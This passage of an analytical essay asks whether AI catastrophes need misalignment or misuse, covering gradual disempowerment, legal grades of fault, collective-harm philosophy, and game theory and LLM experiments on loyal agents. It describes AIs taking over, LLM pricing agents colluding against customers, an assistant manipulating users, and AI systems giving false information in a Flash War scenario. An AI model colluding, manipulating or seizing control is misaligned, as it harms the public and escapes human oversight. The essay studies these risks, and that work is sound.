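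In Davidson's second attempt, researchers know how to align AIs. Companies find that truthful AIs make them look bad, so they stop offering such AIs and then hide this even from their own employees. Governments prefer AIs that flatter their motives. A few people keep honest AIs, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and would lose any vote on what humanity does with the stars. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected, but he still thought the risk was small. AIs have to be truthful about anything people can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to what people can't check. The companies' own staff would also have strong reasons to want honest AIs.

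One of the paper's authors offered a shorter story, in which a leader decides to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and then let an AI do as it likes with her domain. The more leaders accept such deals, the harder it is for the others to refuse and stay in business. Davidson thought this involved misalignment, because the leader could otherwise leave her domain to an AI that represented her. The author insisted that it didn't, and that people sometimes have to trade the long term for the short term. But the leader only has to make that trade if an AI that won't represent her performs much better than one that would. The author did expect a large alignment tax of this kind. In that case, an unaligned AI still inherits the domain, although the leader knowingly agreed to it.

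Another participant described how rulers with entirely obedient AIs might get rid of humanity. They could keep everyone alive for a small part of their fortunes, but might come to prefer a different successor. A ruler might pay for a simulation that replays the best experiences humans ever had, or for a new race of AIs that imitate humanity at its best. The AIs do as their owner asks, and afterwards no human is in control. This comes closest to what the critic wanted. But somebody chose the outcome, and most people would call that misuse if the rest of humanity had no say.

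The stories that work without misaligned AI therefore require powerful people to adopt, and stick to, a belief that leads to humanity losing its future. That isn't absurd, but it makes Davidson's low estimate understandable. Most of Duvenaud's pessimism doesn't depend on such stories either. He told Wiblin he thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely get some way along before alignment fails or AIs take over much faster.

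Someone who treats the two outcomes as one can accept everything Davidson says about who ends up in control and be just as alarmed. A commenter who defended the paper grouped them this way, and put the probability of gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with the loss of democracy at about 40%. That was about four times their probability for a direct takeover by scheming AIs after precautions.

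### Would people let it happen?

In the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička examined the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and another gradual scenario, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He found that feedback only increases the danger in both scenarios. Neither includes feedback that reduces it, such as a protest movement that wins restrictions, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

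Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think is happening, as when customers hear that a bank is about to fail and cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Societies would therefore react to advanced AI well before it had its full effect. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by expecting a technological singularity rather than by the singularity itself. Some of this anticipation is already visible. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* told a general audience that researchers think people should prepare for gradual disempowerment now.

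This is a fair criticism of the paper, but it applies less to Duvenaud, who expects a great deal of opposition and thinks it would provoke the crackdown. A movement against AI might win good laws, but it might also start a civil war in which each side has to rely on its machines more than before. Jedlička gives us a reason to think a quiet, steady decline is less likely, but no way to predict who would end up with the most power.

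### Is power concentration misuse?

Davidson's two options were misalignment and power concentration. The objection to multipolar stories holds only if power concentration is misuse, and often it isn't. A general who uses loyal drones to cancel an election is clearly misusing AI. But Davidson also described a route in which elites let markets, competition and cultural change take their course, and everyone else loses power. He said the outcome resembles a power grab but the mechanism is very different, because nobody has to seek power explicitly or illegitimately.

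Suppose a retired dentist has her savings in a fund that owns shares in AI companies. Her loyal AI reinvests the returns, and after 20 years she is enormously rich. Meanwhile, a billion people who owned nothing have lost their wages, and their governments have stopped listening to them. Neither she nor the other shareholders have deceived or threatened anyone. Something like this could begin well before AIs act on their own, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with autonomous AIs.

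Many real cases would fall between the dentist and the general. One of the paper's authors said that slower change makes it harder to tell a selfish power grab from an effort to grow fast enough to survive, and asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab. Greenblatt expected some people to grab power deliberately, for example by denying others access to good AI advisers. Once wealth has drifted to a few people, it would also be easier for one of them to seize the rest.

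A drift of influence towards the rich isn't necessarily a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of ways AI might end civilisation, holds that anyone predicting catastrophe from concentrated power must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The dentist's poorer neighbours might live very well on a small tax on her wealth. Davidson suggested that governments could tax AIs once to give everybody some capital, require people to keep it invested, and let them spend only the interest, so that nobody's income would depend on new generosity every year. Because a few owners could take it all away, some would still call the neighbours dominated, but they would have food and homes.

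The harm becomes severe if the owners block such a law while other people go hungry. Somebody is then making choices with known victims, though each shareholder may have cast only one vote among millions.

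## Is knowingly accepting a small share of a large harm a kind of misuse?

Someone who casts one vote among millions for a policy that starves people does something wrong, but it isn't the same kind of wrong as terrorism. The dilemma behind the objection counts both as misuse, because its third premise covers harm a principal accepts as well as harm a principal wants. Most people in multipolar stories only accept harm, so the objection depends heavily on this premise.

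### Bob's business

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) imagined a man called Bob who is deciding whether to get an AI that plans strategy for his business. The business will thrive with it and he will struggle without it, a difference that will change his life. Such AIs are profitable for many companies, but in the long run they gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that if this continues, AIs will control everything within several hundred years. He probably gets the AI without hesitating, just as businesses buy petrol vehicles even if the people involved expect climate change to be catastrophic in the distant future. Eventually the AIs put all the resources in the universe into many thriving 21st-century businesses, which makes the future worthless.

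Grace tried to classify this outcome as misuse (the people involved wanted it), misalignment (only the AI wanted it) or accident (it happened through error). The strange values that eventually win belong to the AIs, which suggests misalignment. But they win only because people like Bob knowingly chose this future over a long and glorious one in which their businesses did less well, which sounds like misuse. The people who built the technology or wrote the laws may never have meant to leave such a decision to Bob, in which case it was an accident for them.

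She concluded that it doesn't always make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values. The technology created an option that suited both Bob and the AIs but was worse for the rest of the world, and they chose it together. She denied that this was a "weird corner case" and called it a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. Bob's purchase is an ordinary one. His only failing is that he cares more about the next 30 years than about the next 300, as do most customers of most businesses.

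The example weakens the objection less than one might expect. According to the objection, every harmful step involves misalignment or misuse, and Grace thinks the one in this example needed both. She also stipulates that the AI is misaligned. If it were loyal to Bob, and then to whoever inherited his business, people would still own the resources at the end and could spend them on something better. A defender of the objection can therefore say that alignment would have saved the future, whatever Bob was willing to accept. The example does cast doubt on the idea that misalignment and misuse catastrophes are separate groups with separate remedies.

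A story by Critch and Russell is a better test of the third premise, because the AI in it does roughly what people ask. Employers use a free algorithm to predict whether job applicants are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed, and the resulting arrests raise the risk it predicts for those people. Each employer has turned away only a few applicants, and none of them wanted to create an underclass. The harm is far smaller than extinction, and it counts as misuse only if the employers accepted it or should have foreseen it.

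### Grades of fault

Courts often have to deal with people who say they never wanted the harm they caused. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing five grades of fault from the law:

| Grade | The person's attitude to the harm |
|---|---|
| Intent | Aims at it |
| Oblique intent | Doesn't aim at it, but knows it will follow |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a chance of it and goes ahead |
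| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance of it |
| Accident | Couldn't have been expected to know |

The commenter equated only the first of these with misuse. A defender of the objection needs to go further down the table, and the law offers some support for going one step. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a plane owner who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb explodes. English law can still treat this as murder if the jury is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that he knew it. Similarly, under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have adopted at least in part, a person acts "knowingly" if he is aware that the result is practically certain.

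Ashton also considers an unreliable bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but Ashton counts their deaths as obliquely intended because they are nearly certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds.

Bob doesn't meet either of these tests. He only suspects that AIs will take over, and his plan could succeed completely without a takeover, since his business could thrive for decades before somebody brought the AIs under control. The next grade down is recklessness, which the *Model Penal Code* defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk that harm will result from one's conduct. The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Bob is conscious of the risk, but he is reckless at most, because the AIs would probably take over whether or not he bought one, and law-abiding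 people around him are buying the same product.

An AI company in a race is easier to classify than Bob. Suppose its executives think their next system has a 5% chance of escaping human control, and they build it because a rival would otherwise get there first. Their conduct is much more closely linked to the harm than Bob's, because their own system might do the damage. They seem reckless, even though they would presumably argue that the risk was justified because the rival was less careful. They might add that everyone in their situation was racing, but a standard based on normal behaviour works badly when a whole industry is taking the risk.

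A passive regulator may not be on the scale of culpability. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone is liable for failing to act only if the law defining the offence says so or another law imposes a duty to act. An inspector who has a legal duty to examine AI systems and never opens the files could be negligent, or reckless if she knew what was in them. A legislator who never created the inspector's job has broken no such duty.

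This is odd because the legislator may have had more power than anyone else to prevent the catastrophe. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. According to the study, customers and other downstream users would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the most severe harms. So Bob, who knowingly chose the bad future, is among the people least able to prevent it.

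### Accidents and blame

Krueger rejected the usual labels, "accident" and "misuse", for cases like these. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, without properly accounting for the harm to others. He thinks calling that harm an accident excuses them, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. But "misuse" suggests a supervillain who deliberately destroys the world, and almost nobody wants to do that. He thinks most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of extinction for a large personal benefit.

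Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that "accident", when used about a product, tends to imply blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to Shah much more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers would make people think the solution was for developers to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

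Much of this disagreement is about connotations. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name but still assigned plenty of blame. Krueger later clarified that he mainly objected to using "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy. He and Shah both think that the people who cut corners are at fault. This is compatible with Krueger's point about incentives, because a company can be blameworthy for taking a risk even when its competitors make the risk very hard to refuse.

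Rob Bensinger raised a practical problem with labels based on fault. A machine learning researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work may hear about "recklessness risk" and conclude that the warning is about somebody else. This is especially a problem in multipolar stories, where most people have respectable reasons for each thing they do.

### When one contribution makes no difference

Bob might also say that his purchase changed nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether a large harm can make an act wrong if the harm would have been just as bad without the act.

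In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each of these "Harmless Torturers" was acting just as wrongly as before, because each knows that together they inflict great suffering.

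Knowledge is essential to this explanation. Under Parfit's principle, people act wrongly if they take part knowing the facts and believing that enough others will join in. He also considered a torturer who presses the button alone, when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit was inclined to think this was wrong too, but knew many people who disagreed.

Bob is more like the fishermen in another of Parfit's examples. Each fisherman catches more if he doesn't limit his catch, and this has only a trivial effect on each of the others. They believe trivial effects don't matter morally, so they never do anything they think is wrong, and within a few seasons they can't feed their children. Parfit thought they should change their moral views. He argued that common-sense morality works best in small communities, where a person who does great harm must affect somebody enough to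 give them grounds for complaint.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, took nearly the opposite view of climate change. He examined various moral principles and concluded that none shows that individuals have to reduce their emissions. His best-known example is driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. He denied that the drive was wrong, because climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He allowed, though, that it might be morally better not to go. If he is right, and if Bob's purchase is like buying a petrol vehicle, then Bob hasn't done anything wrong, let alone misused anything.

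Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that acts like these often do have a chance of making a difference. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect, but one in 25 causes the suffering of 25 more birds, so on average each purchase costs one chicken. More generally, suppose n people act in the same way, one unknown act triggers a total harm B, and the acts produce a total benefit g. The expected value of each act is then

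(g − B)/n

which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the benefit. Kagan preferred this to simply dividing the harm equally among everyone involved, because a person's "share" doesn't tell us what that person's act changed.

This reasoning can make Bob's purchase look terrible. Suppose, unlike Grace, that the AIs would kill 8 billion people, and that Bob has a one in 10 million chance of being the customer who makes the difference. The expected cost of his purchase is

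8,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 800 lives

No business is worth that. But if far more companies are certain to buy these AIs than a takeover requires, Bob's chance of making the difference is practically zero, and so is the expected harm. Kagan's argument therefore counts against Bob only if the outcome is still somewhat uncertain.

The argument is also hard to apply to the torturers, because no single button press seems to trigger anything. Kagan admitted that such cases need a more complicated answer, and critics have disputed the one he gave. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues against the appeal to expected consequences more broadly. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, was still working on the basic problem, which arises whenever a serious harm would be reduced if enough people chose differently but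 no single choice seems to matter.

Parfit and Kagan argue that small contributions to a large harm can be wrong. Even if they are right, that doesn't establish the objection, because many wrong acts aren't misuse. Parfit's fishermen, for example, may have behaved badly, but it would be strange to say that they misused their nets.

### Harm that creators accept

Critch and Russell have a separate category for harm that people foresee and accept. When a unified group is accountable for an AI technology, their decision tree classifies the harm by what the group expected and intended. Harm is "bigger than expected" if the technology wasn't supposed to have much effect on society, and "worse than expected" if its creators expected a large effect but not the harm. An example of the second is an email assistant that learns to make its users nervous, because nervous users accept more of its suggestions,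 and gradually makes much of the population distrustful. If the creators expected harm but didn't intend it, the category is "willful indifference". Only intended harm counts as criminal or state weaponization.

In their story about willful indifference, a company's automated testing system discovers that the company can attract users by getting them to create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor can't make sense of the system and finds no fault, so the company keeps growing and harming its users.

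This scheme barely covers Bob, because its questions are about an AI's creators and not its customers. If one company made his AI and foresaw the result, the company was wilfully indifferent. If many companies made it and none was primarily accountable, the harm comes under diffusion of responsibility, even if all of them foresaw it. Critch and Russell describe this category as a hedge, in case the categories based on creators' intentions don't cover everything. A defender of the objection who examined each company separately would probably find a lot of indifference and honest error and very little malice.

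The categories also need different responses. Critch and Russell suggest countering criminals by scrambling the code of released software so that its safeguards are hard to remove. For indifferent companies, they want industry standards and AI systems that auditors can understand. When responsibility is diffuse, they propose new norms for everyone involved and institutions that can monitor how all these systems interact and notice dangers that no single company could see.

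### Stretching the word

A defender of the objection can still call all of these people misusers. The third premise then covers anyone who foresaw a harm or should have foreseen it, which saves the objection in most of the cases above. But the word was useful for distinguishing people who want harm from everyone else, and this broader definition loses that distinction. A company that screened its customers for dangerous intentions would approve Bob. Refusing to sell to him alone would ruin his business without improving the future, and refusing to sell to everyone like him would mean withdrawing the product.

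A more moderate definition would extend misuse as far as oblique intent. It would cover deliberate seizures of power, and also an owner who goes ahead after a loyal AI tells him that his factory will certainly poison the town. It would leave out Bob, most racing companies and the passive regulator, because none of them is close to certain that disaster will follow. If their choices caused a catastrophe and every AI was loyal, the objection could not explain it. In a comment on Krueger's post, Seb Farquhar took Krueger to be saying that negligent but unintended harm of this kind might make up most of the existential risk from AI.

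## Can AIs that each serve their owner still cause a disaster together?

Loyal AIs can leave all of their owners worse off, as a small game shows. Suppose two companies each own a loyal AI, and each AI must decide whether to wait for slow human checks before acting. In each cell, the first number is how well company A does and the second is how well company B does.

| | B's AI keeps the checks | B's AI skips them |
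|---|---|---|
| **A's AI keeps the checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A's AI skips them** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's AI keeps the checks, A's AI earns its owner 4 by skipping them and 3 by keeping them. If B's AI skips them, A's AI earns 1 by skipping and nothing by keeping. Skipping is therefore better for A whatever B's AI does, and the same is true for B. Both AIs skip the checks, and each company gets 1 when it could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI pursues exactly its owner's goals and calculates correctly. A more loyal or more intelligent AI would make the same choice, unless it could influence the other AI's choice.

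So making every AI loyal doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the owners. But the outcome doesn't have to be terrible, since a score of 1 might just mean a disappointing year. The game also assumes that the AIs meet only once and can't make binding agreements. If they meet repeatedly, each can keep the checks until the other skips them, and then skip them forever. An AI that breaks ranks earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of a steady 3. If δ is how much an owner values the next round relative to this one, keeping the checks is worthwhile when

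3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds whenever δ is at least 1/3. Only very impatient owners have no way out.

### Raising the stakes

It is hard to make this game deadly while keeping both AIs loyal and sensible. Suppose everyone dies if both AIs skip the checks, so that each owner gets −100 instead of 1. If either AI expects the other to skip, it now does better by keeping the checks, which gets its owner 0 instead of −100 and prevents the disaster. Some danger remains, because each AI would still rather skip the checks while the other keeps them. In the one equilibrium where both AIs use the same strategy, each skips at random about 1% of the time, so both skip and everyone dies about once in 10,000 games.

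The trap is much worse when there are many companies and no single one can prevent the harm. Suppose there are n companies. Each gains b by skipping the checks, and each skip does a total harm of c, which falls equally on all n. Skipping is worthwhile for an owner if

b > c/n

but if everyone skips, each owner ends up with b − c. With 1,000 companies, a gain of 1 and a harm of 100, skipping costs the company that does it only 0.1. All the loyal AIs skip, and every owner ends up 99 worse off.

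If 99 is enough to kill people, this is a coherent example of a catastrophe without any misalignment. The logical version of the objection then holds only if each owner's small contribution counts as misuse. The example is less of a problem for the causal version, because someone still has to explain why a thousand loyal AIs would foresee the catastrophe and fail to arrange a rule against it.

People who plan real deployments already take the milder form of this problem seriously. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with each other, includes a category for agents that rationally pursue their principals' objectives and together degrade something they all share. In one of its examples, agents that manage parts of an energy system draw on the same reservoir. An agent that limits its use soon loses out to agents that don't.

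### AIs that mostly care about people

A commenter gave Critch an example with only two AIs. They ruin the Earth in their only equilibrium, even though each puts a weight of 0.9 on human values and 0.1 on resources.

Without the 0.1, both AIs would have exactly the same goal and no reason to compete. If nobody asked for the 0.1, it is misalignment, and the example supports the objection. But the weights could also come from the owners. An owner might care mostly about humanity and a little about her own company or country, and many people probably give that second concern a weight well above 0.1. An AI that copied her weights would be perfectly loyal, and the game would be the same, with an ordinary human motive in place of the misalignment.

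The example is harder to construct than it sounds, though. Suppose human values and each AI's resources both range from 0 to 1, and each AI gives human values a weight of 0.9 and its own resources a weight of 0.1. Each AI chooses once between restraint and grabbing resources. Human values stay at 1 if neither grabs, fall to h if one does, and fall to 0 if both do. Restraint breaks down only if an AI gains by grabbing alone. It gains at most 0.1 from the resources and loses 0.9(1 − h), so h must be greater than 8/9. But ruin is an equilibrium only if neither AI gains by stopping, which requires 0.9h to be at most 0.1, so h can't be greater than 1/9. No value of h meets both conditions, so ruin can't be the only equilibrium in a game this simple.

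Grabbing can be worthwhile when there are more AIs. If there are a hundred and each one's grab lowers human values by 0.01, grabbing is worthwhile for an AI that gains even a tenth of the resources it could hope for. So the commenter's conclusion is possible, but it depends on the numbers, as the result did in the game with a thousand companies.

The commenter also doubted the example. AIs that bargain badly would probably be bad at acquiring resources too. The equilibrium might be for each AI to attack the other as soon as possible, which could cripple both or leave one in charge. An AI that gives 90% of its weight to human values might be a tolerable ruler.

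### Selfish users

Researchers have started to run games like these with language models. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for an assistant that acts for a user. Half of the strategies were meant to be selfish and half to benefit the group. The models then turned each strategy into code, and the programs played three games. In the first, players can pay into a common fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. In the second, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the players contribute to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvest something that grows back, such as a forest.

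Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of those earning more. After 2,000 generations, they measured how well the whole population was doing on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

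In the larger groups, more than 80% of users ended up with selfish assistants in every game. Willis and colleagues think cooperation did better in small groups because some of those groups contained only cooperators, who earned enough for others to copy them. The common fund also rewards cooperation less as the group grows. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64.

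This experiment comes closest to the game with the two companies. Users who asked for selfish strategies got them, and those strategies beat the alternatives, but the users became poorer as selfishness spread. The losses were far from catastrophic. In the common fund, players who contribute nothing keep their own unit, so the worst outcome is half as good as the best. The shared resource is more worrying, because one round of intensive harvesting by everybody can destroy it permanently. But the assistants were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other, nobody could introduce a rule or punish an offender, and the simulated users cared only about what they earned.

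Willis and colleagues also mention a real case, in which AI companies' web crawlers competed so aggressively to download training data from small code-hosting sites that they knocked some of them offline. The crawlers were presumably doing roughly what their owners wanted, and the outages could have happened without anyone intending them. They were a nuisance, mostly for the sites' owners and users.

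### Prices that rise by themselves

Cooperation between loyal AIs can also be harmful. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AIs set prices for two competing firms. In each of 300 rounds, each AI saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's past sales and profits, and chose its next price. Fish and colleagues told the AIs to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest cooperating with the competitor. The AIs could communicate only through their prices.

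With GPT-4, prices quickly settled above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions: one stressed profit, and the other pointed out that lower prices usually bring more sales. With the instructions that stressed profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged 1.92. The AIs charged 1.79 on average, so customers paid about 22% more than they would have in a competitive market, and each firm's profit was also about 22% higher.

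The AIs kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. They wrote notes to themselves between rounds, so Fish and colleagues could return to an earlier point in a run and replace an AI's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The AI then charged more, by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. Telling the AIs to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make the threat of a price war matter less, had almost no effect. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it.

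These firms face the same kind of dilemma as the companies that could skip their checks, because each can win customers by undercutting the other. Their AIs mostly escaped it by answering high prices with high prices and low ones with low ones. The owners made large profits, while their customers paid higher prices. Competition between loyal AIs therefore doesn't always end in a race to the bottom, and AIs that represent different owners can cooperate at the expense of people none of them represents.

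This harm is hard to classify as either misalignment or misuse. The AIs did what their owners asked, and Fish and colleagues stress that every merchant might have acted in good faith. When they asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it assured them that it wouldn't. One could argue that the AI was misaligned because an honest merchant would disapprove of the high prices, but the merchant might never find out, and an AI that charged less would have served his stated goal worse. It is just as hard to call the harm misuse. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which builds on this work, describes autonomous algorithmic collusion as high prices that AIs produce without anyone designing them to collude.

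Other studies have found similar behaviour. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), AIs that sold several products and chose quantities instead of prices divided the market between themselves. Fish and colleagues also mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which AIs colluded by sending each other messages. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing. One study found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but that growth might have other causes, so it doesn't prove that AIs are colluding outside the laboratory.

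Paying a fifth too much for something is far from a catastrophe. Customers can often buy less, and regulators can investigate once they notice. The overcharge would matter far more if the product were food or water, the sellers were fully automated, and the buyers had no income, but most of the harm would then come from the buyers' poverty.

### Emptying the lake

The owners in the pricing experiments got what they wanted, but in several experiments with shared resources, the AIs failed to serve even the interests they were supposed to serve.

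*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. The five AIs can therefore take 10 tons each from a full lake every month without reducing the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The AIs choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. Two other versions use the same mathematics for sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river.

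Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for a full year in 53.3% of runs, while many of the others emptied it within the first month. An AI that emptied it that quickly caught about 20 tons of fish, when it could have caught 120 over the year by taking 10 a month. That is a bad result even for a selfish owner who wanted fish.

Piatti and colleagues concluded that most of the models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group. Letting the AIs talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. An extra instruction that encouraged them to ask what would happen if everyone did the same also helped. The instruction, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), only states that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. If a reminder like that makes a big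 difference, greed can't be the whole problem.

These models are now very old, but newer ones have made a similar mistake. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of an AI each manage one household's electricity supply, with the goal of keeping it going for as long as possible. Each household produced some electricity by day, needed more at night, and could draw on a shared reserve that replenished fastest when it was half full. The AIs knew that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce it for everyone, but they had no instruction to preserve it and no way to communicate.

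The AIs preserved the reserve when it could replenish quickly enough to meet demand. When demand was 20% higher than its maximum replenishment rate, they almost emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by switching off less important appliances or sharing more of their daytime surplus. Instead, they protected their supply early on, and nearly all of the shortage came in the second half of each run.

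Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what purely self-interested households would do if they planned well. They would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they would drain it, roughly as the AIs did. So self-interest and a shared resource weren't enough to cause the failure. The AIs behaved as if they were too impatient, although the experiment doesn't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve worked or failed to coordinate. Asking for more careful reasoning greatly reduced the problem for Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite but didn't help GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3.

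Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a "system-level alignment failure", since each action looks harmless and the harm appears only in the combined result. In the objection's sense, however, the AIs weren't misaligned, because they were pursuing the goal they had been given, though badly. The consequences were mild. When the reserve ran out, the households bought electricity from the grid, which supplied only about 2% to 4% of what they needed at night over the whole run. The same mistake would be much more serious with a resource that has no backup.

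### Flash War

Weapons are the clearest case in which one mistake could kill everyone. In Critch's story Flash War, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two countries develop AI that monitors foreign arsenals, each hoping to deter the other from attacking. In one version, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and the enemy's allies automatically if it detects an attack. A system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other version, teams of people watch the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate in the same way. One system gives its team false information, and the result is the same.

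Critch accepts that people could call this an accident, and that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But he considers answering threats with threats an essential part of the cause, along with the countries' distrust and their lack of any way to calm things down. Neither country wants the war, and a detector that raises a false alarm isn't pursuing a goal of its own. A defender of the objection might still say that threatening to annihilate a whole population is misuse, even if the purpose is to prevent an attack.

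Carl Shulman doubted that Critch's stories about competing companies could happen without an extreme failure to align AIs with the companies and governments they serve. He thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with loyal AI advisers, but considered this unlikely. A commenter responded with a version of Flash War in which the AIs are mostly loyal and nobody knowingly takes such a risk.

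In this version, leaders hand most military decisions to AIs because they mistakenly believe the AIs are extremely good at making them. The AIs make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate. They tell their leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide their best chance is to keep trusting the AIs. Neither side is sure how determined the other is, and the AIs are bad at bargaining, so the two sides fight until humanity is extinct or can't recover. At every step, the leaders and the AIs believe they are doing the best thing for their own side.

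Shulman found it implausible that leaders would need or choose to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without direction from human leaders should also be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Two such AIs might still fail to reach a deal and destroy both countries, but this usually shouldn't surprise their leaders, because the AIs should have warned them how likely it was.

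The commenter was less confident that leaders would choose so well. They might see an AI outperform people in many other fields and assume it was just as good at handling a military crisis. Competition might make them too eager to deploy it before properly testing its military judgment, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their AIs correctly, it might be because researchers had already done a lot of work on how AIs cooperate, such as building realistic simulations of conflict. And even if leaders could take back control during a war, they might be afraid to do so while the enemy's AI was still fighting at full speed.

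Shulman's reply is strong against an AI that is bad at everything, but weaker against the commenter's AI, which is bad at only one thing. Crises between nuclear powers are rare, so no one can test an AI on hundreds of real ones. Simulations would help, but the language models in the energy experiment could describe sensible plans and still empty the reserve. But this took them many rounds, and a government with a loyal adviser would have had time to notice.

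Some historical evidence supports Shulman. Another participant in the discussion argued that so many nuclear near misses without a war suggest a strong pressure away from the worst outcomes. But some of that pressure came from people. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. The automatic version of Flash War has no people like him, and in the version with human teams, they have orders not to use their judgment.

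### Is incompetence a third cause?

If the commenter's story is possible, it is a deadly example of an honest mistake, which is neither misalignment nor misuse. It would fit Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes, and also the older category of accidents. Honest mistakes were left out when "misalignment" replaced "accident" as the category alongside misuse.

Counting an AI as aligned only if it succeeds would close the gap, but only by making the objection true by definition. Blaming the leaders works better in some cases. Leaders who skip the tests because they are in a hurry are reckless, and a broad definition of misuse could include that. Blaming them works less well if they tested the AI as carefully as anyone knew how and it still failed.

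The simplest way to repair the objection is to add incompetence as a third cause, alongside misalignment and misuse. Its defenders can then still make their more important claim, that structure isn't a separate cause. Incompetence is also a more hopeful diagnosis than structure, because developers have strong commercial reasons to make AIs more capable, and more capable AIs should make fewer mistakes.

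This repair works in only some cases. A far-sighted AI would have preserved the energy reserve, and a better military adviser might have prevented the Flash War. But a better pricing AI might just keep prices high more reliably. In the game with a thousand companies, each AI has already found the best move for its owner, so extra skill helps only if the AIs can use it to change the rules.

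## Would loyal AI advisers help people coordinate before it was too late?

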